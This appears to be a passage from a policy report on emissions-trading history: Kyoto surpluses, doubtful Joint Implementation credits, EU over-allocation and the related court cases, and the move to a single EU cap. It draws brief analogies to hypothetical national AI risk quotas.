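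Doha produced a stronger rule against new surpluses. If a country's new assigned amount exceeded its average emissions in 2008–10, it had to cancel the excess. Kollmuss and colleagues explain that Ukraine had proposed a target of 76 percent of its 1990 emissions while emitting about 42 percent, so the rule would have limited its new units to the 42 percent level. Russia avoided the rule by not joining the second period, but this also left it unable to sell its old surplus to countries that did join.

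### Every participant complied

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) compared the countries' assigned amounts with their final emissions and unit trades in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*. Complete data had become available only at the end of 2015. Of the 36 countries that took full part, 27 emitted no more than they had committed to. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) had a combined excess of about 1 percent of the average yearly emissions that the treaty capped. All 36 complied after using the treaty's flexibility rules.

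As a group, the countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of this margin and the rules on land and forests for 0.4 billion. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the margin would have been about 1 billion smaller. The researchers conclude that changing any one of these factors alone would not have pushed the group over its limit. But if the contributions from hot air and forest credits can simply be added, they come to 2.6 billion, slightly more than the whole margin, so without both the group would have needed other units or further cuts.

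Full compliance with the Kyoto Protocol is weak evidence that it reduced emissions. Shishlov and colleagues did not estimate how much national policies achieved, or how much production moved to countries without limits. But their results show that states generally reported their emissions, traded units and settled their accounts, even when the limits were easy to meet.

### Doubtful credits from states with surpluses

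Under Joint Implementation, a project that cut emissions in one country earned credits that another country could use. Countries had issued almost 872 million of these credits by March 2015, each worth one tonne of emissions. To prevent double counting, the host country had to give up one unit from its own assigned amount for each credit.

That exchange should have made governments careful about issuing credits. In an example from Kollmuss and colleagues, a host country has 10,000 units and would emit 12,000 tonnes without any climate policy, so it has to cut 2,000 tonnes. If it issues 1,000 credits to projects that cut no emissions, it has 9,000 units left and has to cut 3,000 tonnes. The buyer of the credits emits 1,000 tonnes more, the host emits 1,000 tonnes less, and the world total does not change.

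If the same country starts with 14,000 units, it can issue the 1,000 worthless credits and still have 13,000 units, more than enough to cover its 12,000 tonnes. It cuts nothing, so when the buyer emits 1,000 tonnes more, the world total rises by 1,000 tonnes. A host with a surplus therefore loses its reason to check whether the projects are real.

To find out how often this happened, Kollmuss and colleagues randomly sampled 60 projects, reflecting the mix of countries, project types and sizes. They read the available documents to judge whether each project would have gone ahead without the credits. For example, a project that was already running years before anyone applied for credits probably did not depend on them. Claims of additional cuts were implausible for projects that had received 73 percent of the sample's credits, and questionable for projects that had received another 12 percent.

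More than 95 percent of all credits came from countries that could have expected a large surplus, meaning that their emissions in 2003–07 averaged over 20 percent below their target. From this, the study estimates that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Multiplying 872 million by 73 percent and then by 95 percent gives about 605 million.

The largest group of credits, about a quarter of the total, went to 78 projects at the waste heaps of Ukrainian coal mines. The heaps can catch fire, so project owners removed the remaining coal and claimed credits for preventing fires. If their claims were true, the projects would have produced around 30 percent of Ukraine's coal, which Kollmuss and colleagues consider highly unrealistic. Almost all the projects had started at least four years before they were registered in 2012. An official at the Ukrainian agency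 in charge told the researchers that it "did not make a big issue of additionality", the requirement that a project cause emission cuts that would not otherwise happen.

Host governments could approve projects under their own procedures or send them to a UN committee. They approved 97 percent of the credits themselves. Project owners chose and paid the auditors, who faced no penalty for poor work on these nationally approved projects. Ukraine published more project documents than many other countries, but most of the credits it issued were still doubtful.

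The results also varied among countries with surpluses, because not all governments took the opportunity a surplus gave them to be lax. Kollmuss and colleagues have serious concerns about over 80 percent of Russian and Ukrainian credits. Poland also had a surplus, of about 640 million units, but they rate 70 percent of its credits as high quality. Poland excluded projects that were already running or that the law already required, and most of its credits came from cutting nitrous oxide at chemical plants, where companies had little reason to act without payment.

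The estimate of 600 million tonnes depends on two uncertain steps. The researchers had to judge what would have happened without the credits, which they acknowledge is subjective. They also assumed that surplus units would otherwise have gone unused. If countries could have used those units later, the doubtful credits would have changed the timing of some emissions more than the total. The assumption seems reasonable, because over 91 percent of the credits came from countries that probably could not use their surplus in later periods.

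### What the fixed totals prevented

Each project credit that a state issued used up a unit from its fixed total, so a state with few units to spare had reason to avoid issuing unjustified credits. Germany did not expect a large surplus. When its chemical companies applied for credits, the authorities assumed that plants would emit at most 2.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of nitric acid without the project. One operator sued for an assumption of 4.5 kilograms, which would have earned it more credits, and lost. Kollmuss and colleagues rate 97 percent of Germany's credits as high quality.

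Despite the totals, states could still raise their permitted emissions before the accounts closed, through the base year, a special exception or a revised forest limit. They could also leave the protocol. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, when its emissions were well above its target.

The totals did not keep hot air out of the market either. Countries sold less than 4 percent of the surplus units directly, partly because some buyers avoided them and the EU's emissions trading system did not accept them from companies. But that system did accept project credits, and companies used more than 560 million of them. A government could therefore exchange surplus units for project credits that EU companies could use.

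An AI risk budget could have the same problem even if every government stayed within its national share. Suppose State A receives 0.30 points of hazard a year, as in the earlier example, but its three developers would create only 0.06 each under their existing safeguards. The government could let each developer rise to 0.10 without taking quota from anyone or breaking the treaty. State A's hazard would then grow from 0.18 to 0.30, and the world total would still be within its ceiling of 0.60.

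## Why did EU governments give their industries more allowances than they needed?

The Kyoto Protocol left each government to decide how much of its national total its industry could use. EU governments had to put that decision in writing when the EU began trading emission allowances in January 2005. Factories and power stations received nearly all their allowances free, surrendered one for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and could sell the rest. A company that ran short had to buy more, and faced a penalty of €40 a tonne if it didn't.

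The first phase of the EU carbon market ran from 2005 to 2007, before the Kyoto limits applied. In its first two years, companies held about 3 percent more allowances than they emitted. Most industries had too many, while power stations in several western countries had too few.

### How a national allocation plan worked

Each government wrote a national allocation plan that set a total for its own companies and divided it among "installations" (individual factories and power stations). The EU set no total of its own, so the EU-wide cap was the sum of 25 national choices. According to the European Commission (2005), it came to 6.57 billion allowances over three years, or 2.19 billion a year, for about 11,400 installations.

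Governments kept the power to distribute allowances because the allowances were worth so much. Grubb and Neuhoff calculate in *Allocation and competitiveness in the EU emissions trading scheme* that a year's supply was worth €22 billion to €66 billion at prices of €10 to €30. They think member states would never have let the Commission distribute assets of that value to their industries.

Betz, Eichhammer and Schleich (2004), in *Designing National Allocation Plans for EU emissions trading*, compared 16 plans, some still in draft, before trading began. Most governments first chose a total and then worked out each installation's amount, typically with a formula of this kind:

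allowances = past emissions × expected growth × compliance factor

The compliance factor was a number below 1 that scaled down the individual amounts to fit the total. Germany's was 0.9755, so a plant that had emitted 100,000 tonnes a year would get 97,550 allowances. Poland and the Czech Republic planned to use no such factor, so their totals were the sum of the individual amounts.

The Commission then had three months to accept or reject each plan under eleven criteria. The total had to be consistent with the country's Kyoto target and no higher than was "likely to be needed", and the plan could not unduly favour particular companies. A government could also take foreign competition into account. The European Commission's *guidance to assist Member States in the implementation of the criteria* (2004) explained that optional considerations like this one must not raise the total, so a government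 that wanted to give its steelmakers more allowances was supposed to give other companies fewer.

The same guidance left a large loophole, because the Commission interpreted likely need as projected emissions. A government could justify a high total with a high forecast, and governments helped prepare the forecasts.

The European Commission cut 14 of the 25 plans by a total of just over 290 million allowances, or about 4 percent. Poland and Italy accounted for most of the cut. In March 2005 the Commission reduced Poland's three-year total by 141.3 million, or 16.5 percent, and in May it accepted Italy's plan after Italy agreed to give up 23 million a year. The other twelve plans lost about 80 million between them over three years.

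### Forecasts and company data

The planned cuts were so small that a slight overestimate of emissions was enough to turn them into a surplus. Grubb and Neuhoff estimate that the first-phase plans cut allowances to only about 1 percent below projected need, whereas the US programme for sulphur dioxide required cuts of more than 50 percent from past emissions. Suppose a country's companies will emit 100 million tonnes, but the government forecasts 103 million and issues 1 percent fewer allowances than that, or about 102 million. The companies then have about 2 million more allowances than they need.

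Forecasts were also open to negotiation. Betz and colleagues warned in 2004 that allowances would probably exceed emissions if companies that stood to gain from a high forecast helped set it. In their comparison, most plans looked strict relative to projected emissions but generous relative to recent emissions. Italy's draft allowance total exceeded even its own emissions projection.

The figures for past emissions were little better. Before 2005 nobody had a reason to collect emissions data for exactly the installations that the new system covered. Governments relied largely on figures that companies submitted voluntarily and in a hurry, as Ellerman and Buchner explain in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2006). The companies knew that their allowances would depend on these figures, so they had reason to choose the higher number when in doubt. Ellerman and Buchner caution against exaggerating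 this effect, because officials checked the submissions against other information and companies would have cared if a competitor inflated its claim.

Some governments also let companies leave their lowest year out of the average. If a plant emitted 90, 100 and 110 tonnes in three successive years, its average was 100, but without the lowest year it was 105. The company gained 5 percent without misreporting anything. The rule was fair to plants that had closed for repairs in their lowest year, but it made no similar correction for unusually high years.

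The data were worst in the formerly communist countries that joined the EU in 2004. Their economies were changing so fast that past emissions were a poor predictor of future ones, and their governments relied more on projections.

### Lobbying at home and competition with neighbours

In January 2004, Germany's environment ministry published a draft plan based on what industry had already promised in a voluntary agreement. After long negotiations with the ministry of economics and labour, the final total was 15 million tonnes a year higher, according to Betz and colleagues. The increase was only about 3 percent of Germany's allowances, but the country's surplus averaged 18.6 million tonnes a year in 2005 and 2006. If emissions had been the same, the first draft would have removed most of that surplus.

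German industry also opposed allocation by benchmarks, which would have given every producer of the same good the same number of allowances per unit of output. That opposition and a lack of time to develop the benchmarks helped defeat the idea. Another rule rewarded companies that had modernised their plants as far back as 1994. One of its main beneficiaries was the power company Vattenfall, which had invested heavily in eastern Germany. The rule had some justification, because without it an allocation based on recent emissions would have penalised companies for cutting early.

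Companies also pointed to other countries when they lobbied for allowances. Grubb and Neuhoff argue that trade within Europe drove the lobbying far more than competition from outside, since a company could complain that a neighbouring government had treated its rivals better. Austria and Slovenia first planned to make new plants buy their allowances, as the Commission preferred, but both dropped the plan for fear of becoming less attractive to investors. In the end every member state gave new plants free allowances.

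The amounts at stake were often smaller than one would expect from the arguments. At €15 a tonne, giving a country's steel industry 5 percent more allowances than a neighbour's would be worth about 0.25 percent of the industry's value added (its sales minus what it pays for materials and other inputs). For cement and electricity, the figure could approach 1 percent. Grubb and Neuhoff note that price differences within Europe were already larger than this.

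Even a fairly strict government might ask for more allowances. After the Commission had approved 736 million allowances for the three years, the UK requested 756 million, and the Commission refused in April 2005, according to Agence Europe's *Unconditional green light to Czech Republic's national plan on emission quotas* (2005). In *United Kingdom v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the EU's Court of First Instance ruled that the Commission had been wrong to dismiss the request as inadmissible, because a state could propose changes to its plan even if they raised the total. The International Energy Agency's *UK National Allocation Plan 2005* dates the end of the dispute to February 2006 and still gives the allocation as 736 million.

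### Leaving the cuts to someone else

The trading system covered only about 40 percent of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions, so a government could give industry generous allowances and leave its Kyoto cuts to transport, households or farms. The Commission's guidance called this a zero-sum exercise and asked governments to support their plans with realistic projections for the sectors outside the system. Betz and colleagues found that few plans set separate targets for those sectors.

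By May 2004 the governments in the survey had also expressed interest in buying about 50 million tonnes' worth of Kyoto units and project credits a year for 2008–12, including 20 million for the Netherlands. Betz and colleagues see a political reason for this choice. Industry is well organised, while the taxpayers who pay for foreign credits are poorly organised.

Timing also made it easier for governments to be generous. Binding Kyoto limits began only in 2008, so an extra allowance in 2006 did not use up any of a country's assigned amount. The treaty required "demonstrable progress" by 2005, and the Commission asked for a path towards the target, though not necessarily a straight one. Even the later limits did not constrain most of the new member states, because their emissions had fallen far below their targets after 1990. Poland or Lithuania could give its companies all the allowances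 they asked for without requiring anything of its drivers or taxpayers.

### Why industry received more than power stations

When a government did want to reduce its total, it was easiest to cut the allowances of power companies, because they faced hardly any competition from outside the EU. Austria and the UK also thought power companies could cut emissions more cheaply than other industries, and gave these companies a larger share of the reduction.

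Power companies could make money from the system even when they were short of allowances. Suppose a power station emits 100 tonnes, has 90 free allowances and can buy or sell allowances at €20 each. It has to spend €200 on the missing ten. But every tonne it emits uses up an allowance it could have sold, so it counts €20 a tonne as a cost of generating electricity, even if the allowance was free. If the market price of electricity rises by the full amount, its customers pay an extra €2,000 and the company is €1,800 better off. Grubb and Neuhoff report that generators in countries with liberalised markets passed on most of this cost and made billions of euros in profit from it. In France and Spain, regulated prices or government contracts limited the effect.

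A steelmaker that raised its prices in the same way could lose customers to producers outside Europe. That was the argument for giving it all the allowances it needed. But free allowances are a poor defence against imports. Each extra tonne of steel still uses up allowances that the company could sell, so it may prefer to raise its price and accept lower sales, in which case the free allowances mainly protect its profits. Most member states intended to withdraw a company's allowances if it closed the plant. Where it applied, this rule protected production more directly, but it also gave companies a reason to keep inefficient plants open.

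Governments varied widely in how tightly they limited the power industry's allowances. Existing power stations received allowances for 72 percent of their past emissions in the UK and 92.6 percent in Germany, as Matthes, Graichen and Repenning report in *The environmental effectiveness and economic efficiency of the European Union Emissions Trading* (2005). They add that power companies strongly influenced the allocation plans in many countries, so the industry had political weight despite its low exposure to foreign trade.

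### The surplus by country and sector

The first independently verified emissions figures came out in spring 2006. *Stringency and Distribution in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (Kettner, Köppl and colleagues, 2007) used them to compare allowances with 2005 emissions at 9,867 installations in 24 countries. Overall, the installations had a net surplus of 93 million allowances, or 4.6 percent. Those with too many allowances had 264 million to spare, while those with too few were short by 170 million.

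Eighteen of the 24 countries had a surplus. The countries listed are those with the largest surpluses and shortfalls in tonnes, plus Lithuania, which had the highest percentage surplus.

| 2005 | Surplus or shortfall (million allowances) | As a share of allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | +31.8 | +18.5% |
| Germany | +25.5 | +5.2% |
| France | +19.1 | +12.7% |
| Lithuania | +6.9 | +51.1% |
| Italy | −9.3 | −4.3% |
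| Spain | −10.9 | −6.3% |
| United Kingdom | −31.3 | −15.2% |

Power and heat was the only sector short of allowances, by 3.3 percent. Iron and steel had a surplus of 19 percent, pulp and paper 19.5 percent, and cement and lime 7.3 percent. Kettner and colleagues consider exposure to foreign competition an obvious explanation for why governments treated industry generously.

Data from a single year can be misleading, however. Denmark's 29 percent surplus in 2005 came partly from a wet summer, when Nordic hydroelectric plants produced more and fossil-fuel plants ran less. Denmark had also handed out 40 percent of its three-year allocation in the first year. An equal split across the three years would have meant about 31 million allowances in 2005 instead of 37 million, which would have removed more than half of the surplus.

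Graichen and Graichen (2007), in *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers*, averaged 2005 and 2006 for the European Topic Centre on Air and Climate Change, a research group that works for the EU's environment agency. The annual surplus fell to 60 million, or 3 percent. Their figures can be grouped by region and type of installation:

| Average for 2005–06 (million allowances a year) | Combustion plants, mostly power and heat | Other industry, including refineries | Total |
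|---|---|---|---|
| 15 older member states | −53.2 | +46.5 | −6.7 |
| 10 newer member states | +47.5 | +19.6 | +67.1 |
| All 25 | −5.8 | +66.1 | +60.4 |

The older EU members as a group gave industry too many allowances and power stations too few, and the surplus and shortfall nearly cancelled out. The newer members gave both too many. The EU's whole net surplus came from the newer members, which had less than a fifth of its emissions.

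The near balance among the older members depends heavily on the UK, which was short by 41 million allowances a year. The other fourteen had a combined surplus of about 34 million. France and Germany had surpluses in both industry and power, so they had favoured industry without leaving their power companies short.

Part of the contrast between steel and power is an accounting effect. Steelworks produce a waste gas that nearby power stations burn. The power stations record the emissions, but the steelworks receive the allowances and normally pass them on with the gas. Correcting for this reduces the Belgian steel surplus from 37 percent to 5 percent and turns a 15 percent shortfall at Belgian combustion plants into a 3 percent surplus. Graichen and Graichen note the same practice in Sweden and the Netherlands. Together the three countries account for 12.9 million of the 30.6 million surplus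 allowances in iron and steel.

### The price fall of April 2006

Allowance prices had started at around €7 to €10 and later rose to about €30, partly because expensive gas led power companies to burn more coal. On Monday 24 April 2006 the price closed at €29.20. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their companies had emitted 7 percent and 15 percent less than their allowances covered. Similar news followed from France and Wallonia in Belgium, and Spain's shortfall turned out to be smaller than traders had expected. By Friday the price was €13.35, a fall of 54 percent in four days.

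Traders had known the total number of allowances since mid-2005, and they knew the cap was undemanding. As Ellerman and Buchner point out, they were surprised by how little companies had emitted. The price fall is therefore stronger evidence of a mistaken estimate of emissions than of what governments had intended.

After a mild winter, the price of an allowance dropped below €1 in spring 2007. By then almost everyone expected a surplus for the whole phase, and companies generally could not carry unused allowances into 2008, so any left over at the end of 2007 would be worth practically nothing.

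### Surplus allowances or real emission cuts?

A company can have allowances left over because it received too many or because it reduced its emissions. Kettner and colleagues avoid the word "over-allocation" for this reason. In the strict sense, over-allocation means more allowances than companies would have needed if they had made no effort to cut:

over-allocation = surplus − emission cuts

Ellerman and Buchner put the 2005 surplus at 81 million allowances, each covering one tonne of emissions. If companies cut 50 million tonnes because of the scheme, net over-allocation was 31 million. If they cut more than 81 million tonnes, the EU as a whole was not over-allocated, although some countries could still have had too many allowances while others had too few.

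Nobody can observe what companies would have emitted without the scheme, so Ellerman and Buchner estimated it. They started from the figures that governments had collected for the years around 2002, which added up to 2,078 million tonnes. They adjusted for economic growth and the gradual fall in emissions per unit of output, and arrived at 2,150 million for 2005. Actual emissions were 2,007 million, which suggests a cut of about 144 million.

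This method's weakness is that the companies supplied the starting figures. If they exaggerated their past emissions to get more allowances, they would later appear to have cut emissions even if they hadn't. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that the bias would have to be 5 percent in the older member states and 12 percent in the eastern ones for the apparent cut to disappear. They consider both figures unlikely, though they accept that the eastern data were probably more biased. They conclude that companies cut emissions by between 50 and 200 million tonnes, and they call half of the 144 million a reasonable but arbitrary guess.

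Ellerman and Buchner identified over-allocation by dividing each country's net surplus by the combined surplus of all its installations that had allowances to spare. Lithuania scored almost 1, because hardly any of its installations were short. Germany scored about 0.45. The countries scoring above 0.6 had 29 percent of all allowances and a combined surplus of up to 100 million, assuming that none of it came from emission cuts or unusual conditions. The measure can miss over-allocation to particular industries, because a government that gives one industry far too much and another too little gets a low score. Ellerman and Buchner regard that imbalance as an internal matter for the country.

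There are reasons to doubt that industry made large emissions cuts so early. Kettner and colleagues think it very unlikely that new investment or lower cement production reduced emissions in the first year. They expect that companies mostly ran existing equipment more carefully, which could reduce emissions only slightly. Power companies had more options, such as switching fuels, but in western Europe they did not have the large surpluses.

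In their working paper *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009) estimated the missing baseline with a statistical model of historical industrial emissions. Over the full three years, they found over-allocation of 376 million allowances, or 6 percent, and emission cuts of 107 million tonnes. They also found that some emissions were higher than they would have been without the scheme, by 119 million tonnes in total, possibly because companies expected higher emissions now to earn them more allowances later. On these estimates, the first phase left emissions 12 million tonnes higher overall. That difference is well within the uncertainty of any such model, but the cuts, at about 36 million tonnes a year, are below even the low end of Ellerman and Buchner's range. The journal version, by Anderson and Di Maria (2011), again found both over-allocation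 and emission cuts.

### How much was protection, and how much was bad data?

Based on the regional figures, the groups with too many allowances had about 101 million to spare each year. Around 34 million of that was in western industry, 20 million in eastern industry and 47 million in eastern combustion plants. These rough estimates leave out the steel surpluses of Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands, which slightly overcorrects for the waste gas.

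The western third of the surplus best fits a wish to protect national industry. Bad data alone should have produced surpluses in both power and industry, but in the West the surpluses were mostly in sectors that competed abroad, and some governments had said openly that they would ask more of power companies. Even Ellerman and Buchner, who use the term "over-allocation" cautiously, say that it was arguably intentional in industry. Some of the 34 million must still come from padded data, high forecasts and real cuts, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the deliberate surplus than to an estimate of it.

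Protecting firms from foreign competition cannot explain the 47 million surplus allowances in eastern combustion plants, because electricity and heat faced so little foreign competition. A better explanation is that governments had poor data and forecasts for fast-changing economies, and their Kyoto targets were so loose that they had no reason to correct mistakes. Either protection or these mistakes could explain the 20 million in eastern industry. Protection therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the surplus, before subtracting any that came from emission cuts.

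Bad data and favouritism are hard to separate completely, because a government that wants to help its companies can accept their figures. Poland originally asked for about 286 million allowances a year, and its companies emitted a little over 200 million. A gap of some 40 percent suggests that the government made little effort to keep the number down, even allowing for honest forecasting errors.

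The two kinds of generosity also affected the common cap differently. The UK kept its total tight by giving its power stations fewer allowances than they needed, so any favour to its other industries came at the power stations' expense. Poland gave its companies more allowances than they needed, which added a surplus to the EU market that companies elsewhere could buy. If the total of an AI risk budget were also the sum of national plans, a state could use a high forecast to give its AI champion a larger quota without taking anything from its other developers. The extra quota would increase the risk to everyone.

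## What ended national over-allocation in Europe?

EU governments again proposed generous allowance totals for 2008–12, but the European Commission now had independently verified emissions figures and used one formula to cut 23 of the 27 national plans. From 2013 the EU replaced the national totals with a single cap. These changes largely ended over-allocation by governments. However, a new surplus built up after 2008 for other reasons, and companies began to contest the EU's rules instead of national plans.

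### One formula for every plan

Instead of relying on governments' forecasts, as in the first phase, the Commission now took the verified emissions of 2005 as the starting point and applied the same method to every country. The formula in the European Commission's *On the assessment of national allocation plans* (2006) was:

maximum yearly cap = (2005 emissions × growth factor × carbon-intensity factor) + additional emissions

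The growth factor was the country's expected economic growth from 2005 to 2010, the middle year of the new period. The carbon-intensity factor was the expected change in emissions per unit of economic output. Additional emissions came from plants that the trading system had not covered before.

Slovakia, for example, asked for 41.3 million allowances a year. Its installations had emitted 25.2 million tonnes in 2005, the Commission expected its economy to grow by 32.4 percent, and newly covered plants added 1.7 million tonnes. If the economy had grown as forecast without becoming any cleaner, its companies would have needed about 35.1 million allowances, 6 million fewer than the government requested. The Commission allowed 30.9 million, which implies a carbon-intensity factor of about 0.875:

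25.2 × 1.324 × 0.875 + 1.7 ≈ 30.9

The formula still left the Commission room for judgement. The Commission assumed that energy costs, new policies and public opinion would make carbon intensity improve by half a percentage point a year more than its economic modelling predicted. That assumption cut Slovakia's allowances by about 0.8 million a year.

A second calculation made it harder for governments to leave their Kyoto cuts to someone else. If a country was still above its Kyoto target and planned to close the gap by buying units abroad, it had to show that it had a purchasing programme, contracts or tenders, and a budget. Otherwise the Commission reduced its industrial total by

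unsupported purchases × the trading sector's share of national emissions

If a government had an unsupported plan to buy 10 million units a year, and covered installations produced 40 percent of the country's emissions, it would lose 4 million allowances. The Commission treated unproven domestic policies and optimistic transport forecasts in the same way. This second test could not limit allocations in countries such as Poland, whose emissions were far below their Kyoto targets, so the only limit there was the estimate of what companies would need.

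The Commission also objected to how some governments divided their national totals among plants. A few had promised new plants free allowances far into the future, in one case for 14 years, and the Commission considered this unfair to existing plants that had no such promise.

*Emissions Trading in Europe*, a 2008 summary of figures from the International Energy Agency, shows how far the cuts differed between countries.

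| Million allowances or tonnes a year | 2005 emissions | Proposed cap | Allowed cap | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2.9 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 55.5% |
| Estonia | 12.6 | 24.4 | 12.7 | 47.8% |
| Poland | 203.1 | 284.6 | 208.5 | 26.7% |
| Slovakia | 25.2 | 41.3 | 30.9 | 25.2% |
| Germany | 474.0 | 482.0 | 453.1 | 6.0% |
| United Kingdom | 242.4 | 246.2 | 246.2 | 0% |
| All 27 members | 2,122 | 2,325 | 2,081 | 10.5% |

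The country figures in *Emissions Trading in Europe* (2008) also show that the 15 older members together now asked for almost exactly what their installations had emitted in 2005, while the 12 newer members asked for 42 percent more than theirs had emitted. The newer members bore nearly three-quarters of the total cut of 244 million. Some increase was reasonable in fast-growing economies, but Poland's request was almost as large as its first-phase request, even though verified figures now showed that its companies emitted far less.

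### Poland and Estonia win in court

In October 2007 the environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, announced that "we have now fixed the EU-wide cap", in a statement reproduced in OPCOM's *Emissions trading*. The Commission's power to set the cap was already in dispute, because seven countries, all newer members, had sued over their cuts.

On 23 September 2009, the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's decisions on the Polish plan (T-183/07) and the Estonian plan (T-263/07). The trading directive allowed the Commission only to reject a plan, but in both cases the Commission had also set a maximum number of allowances, 208.5 million a year for Poland and 12.7 million for Estonia.

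In *Estonia v Commission* (2009), the Commission argued that it had only set a ceiling and that Estonia was free to choose a lower figure. The Court of First Instance answered that nobody could imagine Estonia doing so after losing almost half of what it had asked for. It said that by imposing a binding limit from its own model, the Commission "effectively substitutes itself for the Member State". The Commission could use a model to compare plans, criticise them and recommend changes, but it could not make those recommendations binding.

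The court also objected to how the Commission had replaced national data. Forecasts require choices about methods and starting figures, and several choices can be valid. If a government relied on credible and sufficient data, the Commission had to respect that choice, even if it thought other data were better. To reject the plan, the Commission had to show what was wrong with the government's figures.

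The judges doubted that 2005 was a typical year for Estonia. Emissions that year were well below the country's reference level, even though its economy had been growing. But that level was the average of the three highest-emitting years in a longer period, so most years will fall below it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that 2005 was unusual.

The Commission appealed, and lost on 29 March 2012. It argued that countries would not receive equal treatment if each could use its own data, and that the market needed scarce allowances to work. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2012) that central limits might make the system more effective, but held that this could not give the Commission a power that the law had left to governments, and that only the EU's legislature could transfer that power.

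Lithuania, Slovakia, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Romania supported Poland at various stages, while the United Kingdom and Denmark supported the Commission. The Commission had accepted the British and Danish plans without cutting their totals. Those two countries had nothing to gain from letting others issue more allowances, and their own companies would have had to compete with companies that received the extra ones.

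### How a power to reject held the totals down

Poland and Estonia gained very few extra allowances by winning in court. After the 2009 judgments, the European Commission pointed out that it had still not approved the original plans, so neither country could issue more allowances until the Commission made new decisions. In December 2009 it rejected both plans again, this time without setting a binding figure.

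Poland had won the right to choose its own total, but the new plan it submitted in April 2010 kept the Commission's total of 208.5 million allowances a year. EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs, reports that the only change from the earlier approved version concerned technical rules for unused reserve allowances.

Estonia held out for longer. It lowered its request from 24.4 million to 14.3 million, as The Baltic Times' *Return to court considered* (2011) reports, but the Commission rejected that too. The main reason was still that the total exceeded what companies were likely to need, according to Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2011). MLex's *EC Statement* (2011) records that the Commission approved a lower figure in December 2011. After the appeal judgment, The Baltic Times put Estonia's final total at 13 million, about 0.3 million more than the Commission had first allowed, so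 Estonia recovered less than 3 percent of the Commission's original cut. Its reported emissions in 2010 were around 14 million tonnes, so it may have deserved somewhat more, but nothing close to its first request.

The outcome depended on the rule that a government could not issue its proposed total until the Commission accepted it, so delay hurt the country that wanted more. If national plans had taken effect unless the Commission lawfully replaced them, Poland's victory could have released another 76 million allowances a year, or 381 million over the whole period.

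Poland had also argued that the Commission missed its three-month deadline for rejecting a plan, because it decided in March 2007 on a plan submitted in June 2006. The plan had arrived without its emissions forecasts or its final list of companies. The court held that the three months had begun anyway, but that the Commission's letter of objections had stopped the period from running. If the letter had not done so, a government could have submitted an incomplete plan and waited for the deadline to pass.

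A body that approved national plans for AI quotas could therefore be effective without the power to write the plans itself, provided that no quota took effect before approval and that the review period began only once a plan was complete. But the Commission also had verified measurements of companies' emissions. An approving body would find it much harder to reject a plan based on a disputed estimate of AI risk if the government only had to show that its figures were credible.

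### One cap from 2013

Governments had already agreed to give up the power to set national caps before Poland and Estonia successfully defended it in court. They settled the main terms in December 2008, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/29/EC* (2009) made them law the following April. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had proposed the change because national caps did not sufficiently guarantee that the EU would meet its targets.

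From 2013, one EU-wide cap replaced the 27 national ones, and governments no longer wrote allocation plans. The cap fell each year by 1.74 percent of the average annual total for 2008–12. Because it was calculated from the second-phase plans, a government that had won a larger total for those years would also have raised the later cap for everyone. If the Commission had accepted all the governments' original requests, the starting point would have been about 12 percent higher.

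Most power companies now had to buy their allowances at auction, which ended their windfall from free ones. Governments kept the auction revenue, dividing 88 percent of it according to past emissions and reserving most of the rest for poorer members. They could therefore bargain over money without adding allowances.

Factories still received free allowances, but under common rules:

free allowances = past output × benchmark × exposure factor × correction factor

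The benchmark was the average emissions per unit of product at the most efficient tenth of European plants. An inefficient plant therefore no longer received more allowances because it had polluted more. The exposure factor was 1 for industries that the EU considered at risk of losing business to countries with weaker climate rules. For other industries it started at 0.8 in 2013 and fell to 0.3 by 2020.

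Several newer member states kept an exception that let them give power stations free allowances for a transitional period if they invested in modernising the sector. Eesti.ca's *Estonian Review* reports that the Commission approved such schemes worth €371 million for Estonia and €194 million for Cyprus. The allowances came from within the common cap, so giving them away cost the two governments auction revenue but did not add emissions.

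### The correction factor

Common benchmarks could not guarantee that the free allowances would fit within the cap, because companies' claims might add up to more than the amount set aside for industry. The correction factor solved this by reducing every claim in the same proportion. In simplified form:

correction factor = free allowances available ÷ total claims

The factor applied only when companies' claims exceeded the allowances available. For example, if the benchmarks entitled companies to 120 million allowances but only 100 million were available, the factor was 0.833 and each company received 83.3 percent of its claim. Bulgaria's Ministry of Environment and Water explains that the reduction applied to all installations except electricity generators. The law firm Noerr's *Emissions trading* (2016) describes the factor as the key mechanism for keeping free allowances within the industrial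 limit.

An inflated claim could still benefit the company that made it. Suppose three companies are each entitled to 40 allowances but only 100 are available, so each gets about 33. If one company raises its claim to 60, the factor drops to 0.714, and that company gets 43 while the other two get 29 each. Because the total remains 100, the other companies lose allowances and have a reason to object. Under the national plans of the first phase, extra allowances had increased the total supply instead.

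Several large companies, including Borealis, Dow Chemical and Esso, challenged the factor in national courts, arguing that the Commission had set aside too few free allowances for industry. On 28 April 2016, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2016) declared the factor invalid, but for a reason that hurt the companies.

To calculate the amount available, the Commission needed data on past emissions from activities that joined the trading system in 2013. Some governments included new activities at plants already in the system, and others did not. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) explained that the Commission was wrong to use these inconsistent figures, and that the correct amount might be higher or lower.

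The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/126* (2017) lowered the cross-sectoral correction factor for 2013 from 94.3 to 89.2 percent and set the factor for 2015 at 86.1 percent. The new values affected only later allocations, because the court let past ones stand and kept the old factor in force until 1 March 2017. Carbon Pulse's *EU court declares invalid ETS free allocation for 2013-2020* had estimated that heavy industry would lose up to 105 million allowances, or 1.6 percent, because of the ruling.

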